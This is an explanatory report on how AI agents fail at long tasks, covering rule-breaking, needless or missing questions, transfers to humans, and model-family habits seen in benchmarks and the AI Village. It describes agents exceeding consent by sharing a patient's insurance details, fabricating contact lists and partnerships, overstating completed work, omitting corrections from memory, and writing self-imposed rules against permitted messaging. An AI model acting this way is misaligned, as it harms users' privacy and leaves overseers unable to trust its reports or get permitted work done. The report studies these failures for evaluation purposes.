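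Continuing can also lead an agent to work on the wrong thing. One of Fei and colleagues' research agents was scored on its average improvement over a reference method across six problems. After four attempts it was ahead on four problems, but its −12.1 on another pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent identified that problem as the dominant one, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and then raised an already good result from +0.38 to +0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the bad problem would have raised it by about 1.0.

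An agent trying to finish a task may also take actions it isn't authorized to take. In Vasudevan and colleagues' test, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome also broke a rule. Those runs averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that followed the rules. Harder cases explain some of the gap, but when the same model broke a rule in one run of a case and followed the rules in another, the run that broke a rule was still six steps longer on average. In one case, a patient allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact his primary care office. The agent later used that consent to book an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number. It was allowed to ask him again, which would have solved the problem. If he had refused, it should not have booked the appointment.

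None of these three long-task benchmarks shows whether an agent can recognise an impossible task. Liu and colleagues' program completed every business task, Vasudevan and colleagues verified a safe route through every patient case, and Li and colleagues built their terminal tasks around reference solutions or working simulators. If an agent never stops early on these benchmarks, its developers therefore learn nothing about whether it can judge when to give up. Dang and colleagues trained only on completed runs, from which a model can learn little about when to abandon a task.

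Real users ask for products that no longer exist and for changes that their accounts do not permit, so a fair test would mix possible and impossible tasks. It would report both how often the agent abandons a task it could finish and how often it continues with one it can't. Either rate alone can mislead. Qwen3-8B, for example, apparently stopped after almost any error in Woo and colleagues' tests, so the second rate alone would have made it look good.

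## Questions, confirmations and transfers that put work on the user

An agent that doesn't know whether to continue, or how the user wants something done, can often find out by asking. In one of Vasudevan and colleagues' patient cases, Claude Opus 5 broke a rule that it could have followed by asking the patient for consent again. But every question takes the user's time, and with some questions the agent gives the user work it could have done itself.

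### Six kinds of demand

| Demand | Justified when | Needless when |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a fact only the user has | the task depends on it and a wrong guess would matter | any reasonable value would do |
| Asking for a fact the user gave or the agent could look up | sources conflict, or the fact may have changed | the answer is in the conversation, a file or the user's history |
| Asking permission | the action is hard to undo, costs money or shares private information, or the user wanted to approve it | the user has already agreed, or the action is harmless |
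| Offering a choice of approaches | the approaches differ in ways the user cares about | one is clearly better |
| Telling the user to carry out a step | the agent lacks the tool, the access or the authority | the agent's own tools could do it |
| Transferring the user to a human | that person can do something the agent can't | the agent could have finished the job, or the person can only give the same answer |

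A needless request for permission wastes the user's time, but it doesn't hand them any of the model's work, because only the user could have given the permission.

Needless questions are harder to count because a model can ask for a fact and for permission in the same question, as in "Shall I pay with the card ending in 4412?" If the user has already named the card, the model doesn't need to ask which one to use, but it may still be justified in asking for permission to pay.

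Some steps belong with the user even if an agent could do them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes how Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in a web browser, lets the user take over to log in and then return control. Many people would rather do that than give an agent their password. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-6 Astra already had the credentials, so it had no such reason to leave logins to users.

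### Why Claude Code stops and why users interrupt it

The best data on these demands in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions in Claude Code. Claude itself classified the reasons the turns ended.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
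| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
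| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most research on agents' questions examines those that clarify a request, but these account for only about one stop in eight. Offering a choice is far more common. The second row is the hardest to judge because it presumably includes cases in which Claude asked the user to run a program and report the output. Such a request handed work back if Claude could have run the program itself, but not if the program runs only on the user's phone. The category doesn't separate these cases, and the same problem affects the requests for credentials.

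On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. It also warns that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures. Plan Mode could account for many of the choices Claude offers.

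The interruptions suggest that some users would have welcomed more questions. In nearly a third of cases, the user supplied context or a correction that Claude had not asked for. But some of these users were probably correcting plain mistakes, which a question might not have prevented. More questions would also have further delayed the 17% who found Claude slow or excessive.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so many permission requests come from the harness and not from the model's judgement. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving every step in advance.

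Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to general-purpose agents use Operator and Manus to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. The participants struggled with an overwhelming amount of communication, and with agents that presumed their trust without earning it and didn't adapt to different styles of collaboration. Asking users fewer questions would reduce the communication but could easily make the problem of presumed trust worse.

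Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. Elsewhere, it says that an agent that stops to ask every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops risks misreading the user. Anthropic therefore includes ambiguous situations in Claude's training.

### Precision and recall

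Scoring an agent's questions requires knowing which facts were missing and where the agent could have found them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agent reads a log of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner has done. Each request leaves out some details, and each detail is either inferable from the log or "ask-only", meaning that only the simulated user can supply it.

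Suppose the owner wants a table at their usual restaurant tomorrow. The log shows which restaurant that is, but the time and the number of guests are ask-only. Two measures then describe the agent's questions:

precision = (ask-only facts it asked about) / (all its requests for information)

recall = (ask-only facts it asked about) / (all ask-only facts the tasks needed)

If the agent writes "Which restaurant, and what time?", it makes two requests. Only one was needed, so precision is 1/2. It asked for one of the two missing facts, so recall is also 1/2. Asking for the other missing fact as well raises recall to 100% and precision to 2/3. Asking for the time twice lowers precision because each repeated request adds to the denominator.

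| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.7% | 60.4% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 70.6% | 30.0% |

Every agent asked about fewer than half of the facts it could not have known, yet between a quarter and two fifths of each agent's requests were unnecessary. Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, so most of its failures came from performing the right kind of operation with the wrong details.

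Ning and colleagues read failed runs by two of the agents and found two patterns in how they failed to ask about missing details. Sometimes the agent never treated the missing detail as something to decide. For example, when the owner asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent left the dates that the app had already filled in. In other runs, the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning often included the question of whether to ask, followed by arguments for guessing.

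Agents responded differently to visible obstacles, asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the owner's preferred option was unavailable. A gap that produces no error may be easy to miss, as a silent tool failure is.

### The price of asking more

Ning and colleagues then added a separate step before each task, in which the agent looked for gaps the log could not fill and asked about them. With this step, both agents they tested completed more tasks but also asked many more needless questions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

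| | Sonnet 5, before | Sonnet 5, after | Qwen3.8-27B, before | Qwen3.8-27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed requests | 29 | 96 | 24 | 78 |
| Needless requests | 19 | 130 | 10 | 50 |
| Tasks completed, of 130 | 51 | 70 | 34 | 46 |

Sonnet 5's recall rose from 26% to 85%, but its precision fell from 60% to 42%. For each additional task completed, Sonnet 5 made about six more needless requests, and Qwen3.8-27B made about three more. Users would probably accept the extra requests when booking flights, but might not when ordering a taxi.

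Agents given more of the log asked fewer questions and wasted fewer of them, but they did not get better at asking about what was still missing. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

A price for the user's time would settle which of these agents is better. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, list three costs of a question: it breaks the user's concentration, it holds up the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions erode trust. They argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs, but leave putting a figure on them to future work. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask when

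(chance of guessing wrong) × (cost of a wrong guess) > (cost of the question)

If an agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong date and a wrong booking takes 30 minutes to undo, guessing wastes an average of six minutes of the user's time, so a one-minute question is worthwhile. If the agent is as likely to choose the wrong file name, but the name takes only a minute to change, guessing wastes 12 seconds on average and the agent should go ahead without asking. Both calculations assume that the user would answer correctly.

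Pu and colleagues did measure the benefit of asking questions. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on them with and without a tool for asking the user. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, asking questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

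An agent that gains a lot from each question may still ask too few. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose by 22 points to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, although it started from a higher rate of 79%. The prompt in all these runs warned that critical information might be missing, so the agents probably asked more than they would in ordinary use.

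One experiment changed only what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The change raised the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed over 300 runs.

| The user is | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| very busy, and the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| not described | 186 | 23.3 points |
| doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
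| waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

With a busy user, the agent gained about 0.13 points per question. The next 62 questions added about 0.11 points each, and the 80 after that added 0.03 each. These small differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with an agent asking its most valuable questions first. How often Sonnet 4.5 asked also depended on what was missing. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the user was waiting and agents could not succeed without the missing detail, and 0.22 when the user was busy and agents could reliably infer it.

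### Redundant and costly questions

A gain per question is an average, so it can't identify which questions were wasted. Pu and colleagues used a judge model to look for specific faults, and four of its flags concern needless questions:

- A *redundant* question repeats an earlier one or asks for something the user has already provided.
- An *unnecessary* question asks about something the task description still contains.
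- An *inferable* question asks for something the agent could have found by exploring its environment.
- The *excessive cost* flag applies when an agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

Over-clarification covers redundancy, unnecessary questions and excessive cost. Under-clarification means that an agent begins before asking about critical gaps, asks too little, or proceeds on an assumption it should have checked. The judge can find both in the same run.

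| Model | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

These percentages include only runs in which the agent asked at least one question. The second column therefore understates the problem, especially for the models that asked least, because it omits runs in which the agent should have asked but didn't.

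The judge most often flagged agents for bundling several questions into one message. Pu and colleagues count this as a fault because the user may answer only some of the questions. But asking three questions together interrupts the user once instead of three times, so bundling may well be better for a busy user.

### Asking about what the user has already said

The agents in *iPrefBench* wasted a minority of their requests, but in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) most questions did not concern anything the user had left out. The benchmark used 74 website tasks. A language model playing one of 44 characters rewrote each request in that character's words. A retired user, for example, might leave out the name of a website or insist on seeing a price first. The agent could ask the character up to five questions. Nine models attempted every task for four characters and once with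 the original instruction. The average share of requirements they met fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the characters' wording.

The nine models asked 609 questions in all. About 146 (24%) asked about a requirement the user had omitted, 323 (53%) asked about one the user had already stated, and 140 (23%) were unrelated to any requirement. If only those 146 questions were needed, precision was 24%.

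Li and colleagues don't report recall, but their figures for GPT-6 Astra give a rough upper limit. In the information-finding tasks, about 200 of 824 requirements were still unstated when the conversations ended. Astra asked 158 questions across all tasks, about 24 of which sought something omitted. Even if all 24 were asked in the information-finding tasks and each concerned a different requirement, Astra's recall on those tasks was at most about 12%.

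The 24% figure understates how many questions were justified, because it ignores whether the user wanted to be asked before the agent acted. On tasks such as booking or sending, agents asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review something first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when the user simply told them to act. A confirmation usually repeats what the user has said, so it looks like a question about a stated requirement even when the user requested it. The judge's labels were also uncertain, since its agreement with two human readers on whether the user had raised a requirement was low (kappas of 0.47 and 0.20).

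| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Questions | Sought something omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
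| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of it. Most models asked mainly on action tasks, although users left out more details on information tasks. Asking questions didn't keep a model's score from falling when the characters made vaguer requests. Grok 4.6 asked almost no questions and lost 28% of its score, the smallest relative loss of the nine models, while Astra lost 36%.

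The scoring also penalised agents for stopping when the user wanted them to. In 138 runs, the user had asked for a draft or a review, or wanted to finish the job themselves, so the agent submitted nothing and the checker recorded a failure. The simulated users considered the task done in 62% of these runs. One character wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped, and the user rated it five out of five. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also stopped at a draft, but the same character rated it two. The ratings are therefore noisy, but the checker systematically fails agents that stop as asked. Using its score as a training reward would teach agents to send offers without the approval users had asked for.

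### Why telling an agent to ask doesn't always help

Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. The model took 9.5 more steps per task, and its score on the characters' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, with five runs changing from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

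Encouraging models to ask questions worked better in *iPrefBench*, and it usually worked in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested web research. Its 211 research questions contain 463 deliberate ambiguities, about two each, such as a description that fits several films. Without a hint, the models asked an average of 0.07 to 0.84 clarifying questions per task. Many kept searching instead, which often led to worse results than guessing outright, perhaps because searching can't reveal which film the user has in mind.

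A reminder that requests might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 40.8% to 53.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from what the simulated user knew. Tao and colleagues prepared a true clue for every ambiguity, and in *iPrefBench* 96.6% of the simulated user's answers were faithful to its hidden information. The characters in *PersonaCUABench* often improvised; 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four characters replied 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent asked nothing and passed.

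Real people also misremember dates and invent preferences when pressed for an answer, so an agent that asks when nothing is missing can introduce errors. Training only on ambiguous requests could teach a model to ask too readily, so a developer would need to include complete requests as well. Training can also cause the opposite error. Kovalenko and Redchych's small model became more likely to take irreversible actions without asking after it was trained.

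### Transfers to a human

In customer service, an agent can transfer the conversation to a member of staff. This is right when the customer needs something that only staff may grant. But if the agent could have solved the problem itself, the customer has to wait and perhaps explain everything again, and the staff member has to do the agent's work.

An angry customer can prompt such a transfer. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated customers in τ²-bench a mistaken belief about what would solve their problem. In one airline conversation, the customer wants to cancel a flight for full compensation and thinks an upgrade to business class would help. The agent finds that the flight has already taken place and correctly explains that it can't refund completed travel. The customer asks whether the agent is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor. The agent reasons that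 it can't grant the compensation and that arguing further wouldn't help, so it transfers the customer.

Wu and colleagues call this a surrender. If the supervisor has to apply the same rule, the transfer only delays the refusal and leaves someone else to deliver it. But the customer did ask for a supervisor, and many companies let senior staff make exceptions, so whether the transfer was needless depends on the company's rules about escalation as well as refunds. This single conversation shows how an angry user can cause a transfer, but not how often that happens.

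The wider experiment measured success rather than transfers. Adding the mistaken belief cut three Gemini models' success rates on airline tasks by a relative 48% to 53%. The losses were similar, at 52% to 53%, when customers also kept insisting until the agent explained itself. Telling the agent to expect insistence and defend its reasoning reduced the losses to between 16% and 29%, so much of the loss was avoidable without a human's help.

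Agents recognised the problem with the customer's idea in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those they never told the customer about it. When agents were instructed to expect insistence, this share fell to between 8% and 10%. Customers who know why a request failed can at least decide whether to wait for a supervisor.

Tests like tau-bench can miss needless transfers because they check the final state of the database. If the right outcome was to change nothing, that state is the same whether the agent politely refuses or transfers the customer.

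The simulated customer also affects the count. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared 483 conversations between real people and GPT-5.2 with simulated versions of the same airline and retail tasks. They sorted the agent's failures into types, including unnecessary escalation, and measured how much the mix of types differed between simulated and real conversations. A distance of 0.24 means that 24% of the failures would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

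With the benchmark's standard simulator, the distance was 0.24 when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer and 0.35 when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Giving the simulator a profile drawn from a real conversation didn't reliably reduce the distance, and one such method raised it to 0.59 with Gemini. Kantharuban and Mueller reduced the distances to 0.18 and 0.28, respectively, by generating customers with their own method, which learns from how real users differ from simulated ones. The mix of failures was still wrong for about a fifth of cases or more, so a developer who wants to know how often an agent gives up on its customers has to check the transfers of real customers.

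## Differences between model families and generations

In the tests described so far, GPT-6 Astra asked users far more questions than Grok 4.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned long tasks much earlier than GPT-5.6 Sol. People who work with several models often describe such differences as a model's character. If a failure pattern comes from the model itself, developers can choose the model whose failures are most tolerable in their product. But a pattern that comes from the harness, the task or the agent's own history may disappear when one of those changes.

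### The AI Village in 2025

The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, provides an unusually long record of models working side by side. Each agent has a Linux computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a shared group chat. The organisers set a goal, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter, and the agents work on it for a few hours each weekday. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, by Tekofsky, one of the organisers, covers April to December, when 19 models pursued 16 goals for 20 to 80 hours each. Tekofsky saw a different weakness in each of the three main model families.

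Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place. During a contest to sell merchandise, it failed for most of two weeks to list a product. It logged its misclicks as system errors and came to treat each new one as another bug. It then published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", and the organisers intervened. The agent had noticed that its actions were failing, but its diagnosis was wrong, so it reported bugs when it should have aimed more carefully. (The organisers fixed its computer at the time, so some of the complaints may have been justified.)

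OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals and worked on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. While the agents were organising an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list existed and lost more than eight hours as a result.

The Claude agents did best on nearly every goal but overstated what they had done. Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. An observer could miss an inflated count like this more easily than a plea for help. In later projects, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the success of a game.

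### What newer models changed

Tekofsky reports that late-2025 models no longer showed several of these habits. Gemini 3 Pro continued after setbacks without expressing distress, and GPT-5.2 neither got sidetracked by spreadsheets nor invented resources. Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 games to Sonnet's 8 in a chess tournament and making 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for an online museum.

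All three newer models came out in November or December 2025, so the organisers had watched them for at most six weeks by the end of the year. Some of the old habits soon returned. According to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a post from August 2026, the agents' goal in January was to elect a leader, but all the GPT agents ran infrastructure for the election instead.

Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no tie to the project, also saw more continuity between the Gemini models. Their article *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how Gemini 3 Pro also reported its own mistakes as bugs. When an organiser explained this, the model sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, and left out the organiser's correction.

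A second charity fundraiser allowed a rough comparison between years. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) reports that the agents raised $510, down from about $2,000 in 2025, mainly because fewer people were following and the chat was closed to them. In 2025, GPT-4o kept "falling asleep" and GPT-4.1 kept looping. GPT-5.4 did neither, but it repeatedly searched the Village's history instead of taking on work. Kimi K2.6, a newcomer from Moonshot AI, spammed message boards and then waited.

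Gemini 3.1 Pro also waited idly. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows that in November 2026, with two days left to gain followers on a social network, the model recorded in its memory that it had achieved the goal with 63 followers, and it named its work sessions "Terminal standby". The organisers had just told it to stop posting on Twitter and contacting people, so it had less left to try, but a goal of maximising followers has no natural end point. Idle waiting has therefore appeared in at least three model families.

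Some of the newest GPT models have a different problem. GPT-5.6 Luna was meant to reach out to other agents, but it filled its memory with rules it had written for itself against messaging anyone. This resembles the sensitivity to boundaries that OpenAI's developers describe in GPT-6 Astra.

Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in the Village, and by June 2026 it was writing that a hostile adversary controlled its computer. The organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, those agents persuaded it to fetch a web page and simulate installing a program, and both worked. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the recovery took nine minutes and that the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later. But Gemini's work did not improve. It kept misclicking and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. The belief in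 an adversary was probably more a result of its failures than their cause.

### Nine hundred traces read by hand

The Village follows a few agents for months, whereas *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) studied many short runs of the same office tasks. It tested IBM's Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). The tasks came from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), which changes details such as file names on every run. An agent could make one tool call per round, for up to 20 rounds.

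Roig sampled 30 traces per model from each of ten scenarios and read all 900 without first preparing a list of failure types. When a pattern appeared, Roig noted it, watched for it in later traces, and went back to check for it in the traces of models already reviewed. This method can reveal unexpected failures, but Roig gives no measure of how well a second reader would agree. The table adds up the successes reported for each scenario.

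| Task | Runs per model | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create files and folders | 60 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| Copy lines from a long text | 60 | 48 | 53 | 57 |
| Calculate figures from data files | 90 | 3 | 45 | 80 |
| Query a database | 90 | 37 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 300 | 146 | 217 | 261 |

Four types of failure recurred:

- *Acting before looking.* The agent guesses the names of tables or columns when a tool could list them.
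- *Substituting something similar.* Asked about a company that is not in the data, the agent reports figures for one with a similar name, although the right answer is zero.
- *Using irrelevant data.* The agent multiplies an order's total by a price from another table, apparently because the price is there.
- *Breaking down under load.* After pasting a large file into its code, or after repeated errors, the agent writes malformed tool calls or endless repeated text.

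The third type affected all three models, including DeepSeek V3.1 in 10 of 30 runs of one task. The models differed more in how they recovered from errors. In one run, Granite left out a closing brace in its first call, received an error message that mentioned the format, and failed in all 19 remaining rounds. In a text task, it recovered from badly formatted calls in two runs but not in six others.

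Llama tended to send several calls at once, which the harness did not allow. A software update had accidentally removed this rule from the prompt. Llama corrected its calls using the error message, usually after one to three attempts. In one data task, 21 of its 22 successes began with a wrong guess at a column name. Its code returned an average customer age of zero, and Llama identified this as impossible and corrected the code.

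On the hardest data task, Granite succeeded once in 30 runs and Llama twice, but they failed differently. Granite usually read the files and estimated the totals without calculating them. Llama wrote code to calculate them, but in 14 of its 28 failures it began generating text without stopping while debugging.

Roig concludes that recovering from errors predicts success better than getting things right at first, but the traces only partly support this. In the simplest database task, all 30 of DeepSeek's runs succeeded because it inspected the tables before querying them, so it had no error to recover from. Roig also rates recovery only in words such as "medium" and "high". The summary table puts Llama above Granite on every measure of recovery, but in describing Llama, Roig writes that its recovery can be much weaker than Granite's.

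The evidence that training matters more than size comes mainly from two versions of DeepSeek. V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture, but V3 scored 59.4% on the full set of 19 scenarios and V3.1 scored 92.2%. V3 barely beat Granite (58.5%), which is about a twentieth of its size. Roig attributes V3.1's gain to reinforcement learning, which follows the main training and rewards a model for successful behaviour. The comparison convincingly shows that size isn't enough, but it can't show which part of the training helped because, as Roig acknowledges, the developers keep the details secret. Roig's other example, Llama's near tie with the much smaller Granite on the hardest data task, is unrepresentative, since Llama succeeded in 71 more runs overall.

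Small changes to the prompt also removed some of these habits. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when told to begin with the database's structure. On another database task, DeepSeek V3.1's success rate rose from 53% to 88% when the prompt added that the answer for a missing company was zero. How careful DeepSeek was also varied with the task. In 27 of 30 database runs it checked which region codes existed, but all ten of its failures on the hardest data task came from not looking up such values.

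### The model, its memory or its neighbours

The Village has only one copy of each model, which carries its memory from one goal to the next. Tekofsky therefore asks whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have learned to expect bugs, or whether a few early misclicks led this one to expect them. The harness can also change an agent's beliefs when it compresses the agent's memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro once noted some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were talking in circles. After compression, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

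The agents also influence one another. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents accept the Gemini models' reports of bugs and stop attempting tasks they could probably have done. To someone who saw only the Claude agent's behavior, it would seem prone to giving up. Shared information can also help. When agents in a gaming contest told each other which games they were winning, others switched to those games and scored more points. In a rerun without shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it tried.

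Descriptions of the families don't always agree. Kozobarich and Horwitz write that Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't known for false reports, while the August 2026 post says that Gemini models casually make up data. The same post says that the organisers have not caught Claude models cheating, although they had earlier caught them inventing partnerships. Each claim depends on what the observer counts as a false report or as cheating. The family labels began partly as a joke in September 2025, when AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* invited readers to pretend that each laboratory's models were a family with its own quirks. People who expect a quirk will find it more easily.

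### Traits that survive a change of task

Better evidence for stable differences comes from comparing many models across many tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 traces from public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models and 50 harnesses. They measured 211 features of what agents did and 107 features of how they wrote. For each feature, they estimated

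value in one run = average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

and subtracted the task and harness effects. They then kept only the features that were consistent across a model's runs on the same task, separated models in similar ways on different tasks, and varied enough between models. Of the 318 features, 79 passed: 45% of those about wording but only 15% of those about actions. Models apparently write in a more distinctive way than they act.

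The last test required differences between models to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance, so a feature could pass even if the other 90% came from differences between runs of the same model. The equation also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, so it would not capture a harness that makes one model quit early and has no effect on another.

The 79 features formed six traits, none of which measures looping, early stopping or handing work back. The nearest is *planful*, which describes a model that states its next step and plans again after checking a result. It was the only trait that correlated positively with success (0.38), and newer models scored higher on it. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were near the top.

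Other traits changed within a family. The Claude 4.0 to 4.5 models were among the most *energetic*, meaning that they narrated their checks with phrases such as "let me check", but Claude Opus 4.8 was among the least energetic. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire were almost unrelated to their measured traits, so asking them about themselves would not have revealed these differences.

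*AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models by how they repair errors. Models in one family often share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, so a suitably awkward input makes them fail in the same way. They then respond differently enough to be told apart. In tests that disguised the models' identities, this method recognised Llama-3-8B in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based on writing style. This supports the idea that individual models, rather than families, have characteristic ways of repairing errors.

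Such habits show only where the harness gives the agent some choice over its actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) tried to predict each agent's next action from its past behaviour. Predictions were right 82% of the time for Agentless, whose harness follows a fixed procedure, and 50% of the time for Claude 3.5, which chose its own steps. The predictions for Claude 3.5 were still 33 points better than a simple baseline. For agents in Moatless, a harness that restricts the choice of action, the gain over the baseline was only 8 points, because the harness already determined most of what they did.

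### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To show that a way of failing belongs to a model, a tester would have to keep several things the same:

- *The task and the fault.* Each model should start from the same saved state and read the same error. Difficulty matters a great deal: *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 traces in which longer runs failed more often, until the researchers controlled for difficulty and the relationship reversed.
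- *The harness.* The tools, instructions and limits should match. The tester should then repeat everything in a second harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on finance tasks after it moved to Codex.
- *The memory.* Every copy should start with an empty memory or with the same one. Giving Gemini 3 Pro the memory of Gemini 2.5 Pro would show how much of the search for bugs came from the notes.
- *The company.* Agents should work alone, or with teammates whose messages follow a script.
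- *The number of runs.* One copy per model isn't enough, because two runs of the same model often end differently even without a fault.

Xu and Wu's experiment with expired logins met most of these conditions. The error message with the unusable terminal command lowered recovery far more for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6 Luna, which is a real difference between two models of the same family and generation.

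The reasoning models in Kraishan's study also differed from instruct models in the same family. Other habits depend on the setting as well as the model. For example, gpt-oss-120b looped in searches but rarely in puzzles.

### Distress after repeated failure

Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help might have come from its accumulated memory. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether models without such a history would write similarly. They gave nine models from seven families the same questions, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer, up to seven times in a row. A typical rejection was "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10.

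More than 70% of the longest conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, reached a rating of at least 5. Gemini models also had elevated ratings but stayed coherent, while Gemma's replies sometimes degenerated into capital letters and emoji. The rate was below 1% for every model outside these two families. The test involved no stored memory, other agents or misclicks, so the Village's conditions probably don't fully explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's outbursts.

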